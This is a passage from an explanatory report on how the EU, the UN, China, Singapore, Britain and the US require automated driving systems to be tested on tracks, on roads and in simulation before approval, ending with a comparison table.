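The regulation accordingly requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service, collect data on safety incidents and report relevant ones to the authorities. Each vehicle must record 17 kinds of event, including collisions, emergency manoeuvres and requests to remote operators, along with the software version running at the time. In a case like the Austin school bus incident, where a remote worker gave the wrong answer, investigators could therefore see when the car sent its request and when the answer came.

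### What a European approval permits

An approval lets the manufacturer sell the vehicle for use within its declared ODD. Adding a new city to the ODD requires an amended approval and possibly more tests. Member states can still regulate driverless vehicles on their roads, and a local transport authority can ask an operator to show that its whole service is safe.

Under the EU scheme in place since 2022, manufacturers can also register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The Commission has decided to lift that limit for automated valet parking first, and the 2026 amendment adds the tests this requires. A car parking itself may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anything in its path, even pedestrians who were hidden from view. Testers place the smallest object the system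 is supposed to detect in eight positions, including behind a curve and at the top and bottom of ramps.

The EU has no common test for development driving, and companies apply to individual countries for permission. *Guidelines on a Uniform EU-Wide Procedure* (2024), a draft that national experts discussed in June 2024, proposed a common application and a way for countries to recognise each other's permits.

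### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, countries meeting at the United Nations in Geneva established the first global technical regulation for automated driving systems (ADSs). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the United States, China, the EU, Japan and Britain among the 12 parties that voted for it. Three countries abstained.

The same meeting approved a companion, draft UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise each other's type approvals. The United Nations notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will be considered adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation has a different legal basis, so that countries without type approval, such as the United States, can use the same technical requirements.

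Both require an automated driving system (ADS) to drive at least as well as a competent human. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track testing and real-world trials. They must also show that their test methods are credible. A company that relies on simulated pedestrians, for example, would need evidence that its vehicle responds to them as it does to dummies on a track.

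The results go into a safety case, in which no single test has to support the whole argument. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its vehicle responds safely to pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans. It might stage 300 different crossings on a track, simulate thousands more, and use road data to estimate how often the vehicle meets such a pedestrian. Passing all 300 track tests would suggest a failure rate below 1% for similar crossings. The simulations would cover a wider range of speeds and distances, and the road data would help convert the failure rate into a crash rate.

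A company writes its own safety case and may leave out a hazard it hasn't thought of. The UN rules address this weakness partly through independent audits of the company's safety management, described in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and partly through monitoring after deployment. Manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*.

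In March 2026, Japan's representative told the UN vehicle forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach can cover a robotaxi, a lorry and a shuttle without a separate test for each, but it depends heavily on how well the assessor understands the manufacturer's evidence.

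### Confirmatory tests

The assessor's own check is the confirmatory test, described in paragraph 8.3.3.1 of draft Regulation 185. Officials and industry have been drafting guidance on it, and in their proposals the test is far from a fixed driving exam.

The European Commission proposed in April 2026 that the choice of scenarios should depend on the vehicle's features, its ODD and the claims in its safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the tests can take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. Testing outside is useful because a vehicle that can't drive in snow still has to recognise snow and stop safely. The proposal would also let assessors run confirmatory tests in a simulator instead of on a track, if the simulator is suitable, whereas the EU's own regulation requires physical tests.

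SAE International proposed that confirmatory tests should verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's results, except for road tests, which nobody can replicate precisely. Track tests have the advantage of being repeatable. If a manufacturer reports that its vehicle stopped two metres short of a dummy, an assessor can repeat the run and measure the distance, but can't recreate the traffic from a road test.

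A failed confirmatory test would not automatically fail the vehicle. Under a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the assessor gives the results to the manufacturer, which runs the same tests. If the manufacturer gets the same result, it has to develop a remedy and provide evidence of it. If it gets a different result, it and the assessor discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next.

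This procedure protects manufacturers from badly staged tests, but it could let an intermittent fault go undetected. A vehicle that hits the dummy in one run out of five has a 33% chance of passing five repeats in a row. The guidance should require enough repeats to detect a fault of the suspected frequency, and should not treat a few passes as cancelling a collision. The forum won't consider adopting the guidance until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), so there is still time to add this.

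### China

China's mandatory standard GB 44721-2026, which takes effect in July 2027, requires third-party tests on a track, on the road and in simulation. At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative said the planned national rules were based on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions.

A Chinese pilot programme for Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves but can ask a person to take over, already combines the three methods. According to GlobalAutoRegs, researchers there were concerned that self-driving systems didn't follow traffic rules consistently, and developed 398 criteria for checking the systems.

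China's 2021 national rules for trials before approval require a company to have closed-site test results from a third-party body before it can apply to drive on public roads with a safety driver. Before the vehicle can be used in demonstration services with passengers, it must complete 240 hours or 1,000 km of road testing in the intended area without causing a crash or breaking traffic law.

However, 1,000 km is a short road test. At the crash rate Autoware had in the Michigan simulation, a vehicle would have about a 15% chance of covering that distance without a crash. The requirement is more useful for checking how the vehicle handles particular streets than for estimating its safety.

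### Singapore and Britain

Singapore gives a closed course the most clearly defined role. A vehicle has to pass the Land Transport Authority's Milestone 1 assessment on a closed circuit before it can begin trials on public roads. The circuit, which Nanyang Technological University runs with the authority, has junctions, a bus stop, equipment for simulating rain and an area that can be flooded. A pass permits only trials with a safety operator on board, in places the authority has approved.

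This is close to Peng's plan for the Mcity ABC Test. A single course works well in a city-state, where one authority controls the roads and the course can reproduce most of the local road types, but it could not do the same for a country with both deserts and snow.

Britain doesn't require an official track test before road trials. Under its code of practice, a company can test on public roads without a special permit if the vehicle is roadworthy and insured and a safety driver, in or out of the vehicle, is ready to take control. Companies are expected to test privately first, but they judge for themselves when the vehicle is ready.

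For commercial use, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is stricter, requiring both technical approval and a separate government authorisation as self-driving. To be authorised, a vehicle must satisfy the "self-driving test", which is a legal definition rather than an exam and requires that the vehicle can drive itself "safely and legally". The government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

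The act also makes a named company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. If nobody on board is ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Inspectors can investigate incidents, and the government can fine companies or suspend an authorisation. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services before then. The act doesn't set how much testing should happen on a track and how much on a road.

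### The United States

US federal law requires no driving test for an ADS, on a track or anywhere else. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can buy vehicles to check compliance, investigate defects and seek recalls. Those standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. A company can therefore sell a conventional car with an ADS without showing federal regulators that the car stops for pedestrians.

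Vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals are harder to certify, because many of the standards assume a human driver. NHTSA has studied how 81 of them could apply to unconventional designs. A manufacturer can ask for an exemption, which has traditionally covered no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. Resolving these equipment questions would not test how well the vehicle drives.

NHTSA uses track tests for driver assistance. A rule it issued in 2024 requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks, with compliance originally due by September 2029. These vehicles must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. The rule includes detailed test procedures, but manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Track tests suit automatic emergency braking because it performs one narrow task and a person remains responsible for the rest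 of the driving.

For ADSs, the federal government relies mainly on in-service monitoring. Companies must report certain crashes, and in March 2026 NHTSA sought to simplify those requirements and extend them for three years. Because this approach relies on reports, some faults are discovered only after the public has been exposed to them.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles also requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A second agency regulates paid passenger services. Before testing on public roads, a company has to test its vehicles under controlled conditions that resemble their operational design domain (ODD) as closely as practicable. The company runs these closed-course tests itself and decides whether the vehicle is safe enough, without an outside examiner.

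In April 2025, the department proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles for cars before a company could move from one permit to the next. By the 3/n rule, driving that far without a crash would show only that a vehicle crashes fewer than 60 times per million miles, which is 20 times the human rate in Michigan.

Federal rules may change, but the US vote in June didn't make the new global regulation American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting the regulation. A country that decides it can't adopt it must give its reasons in writing. NHTSA's separate plan for tests of behavioural competence, which resembles Liu's proposal for a national test, has a target date of 2028.

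The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill from early 2026, proposed requiring manufacturers to prepare a safety case and raising the exemption limit from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000. Requiring a safety case would be a substantial improvement on self-certification of equipment alone, if NHTSA had the staff and the power to challenge what companies wrote.

### Where a closed course is enough

The answer depends on whether a person is still supervising the vehicle.

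| System | Before supervised driving on public roads | Before sale or service without a driver |
|---|---|---|
| EU | National permits, with no common track test | Track tests, road tests and a review of the safety evidence |
| UN rules | Not covered | Virtual, track and road tests by the manufacturer, with checks by an assessor |
| China | Third-party test on a closed site | Third-party track, road and simulation tests from July 2027 |
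| Singapore | Government assessment on a closed circuit | Case-by-case approval after trials in traffic |
| Britain | No official test | Technical approval and government authorisation |
| US federal law | No driving test | No driving test |
| California | Company's own tests under controlled conditions | Permit based on the company's evidence, including road testing |

Singapore and China both require autonomous vehicles to pass a closed-course test before entering public roads, and both still require a safety driver afterwards. Neither treats a pass as sufficient evidence for general driverless service. American federal law has no driving test, so it does not require a closed-course one.

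Valet parking could become an exception in Europe. The 2026 tests don't specify whether to use a track or a road, and a multi-storey car park closed for the day has the same ramps, pillars and blind corners as an open one. Because the vehicles travel at 30 km/h or less and face a small set of possible hazards, testers can reproduce nearly everything in the ODD except the unpredictable behaviour of people walking back to their cars.
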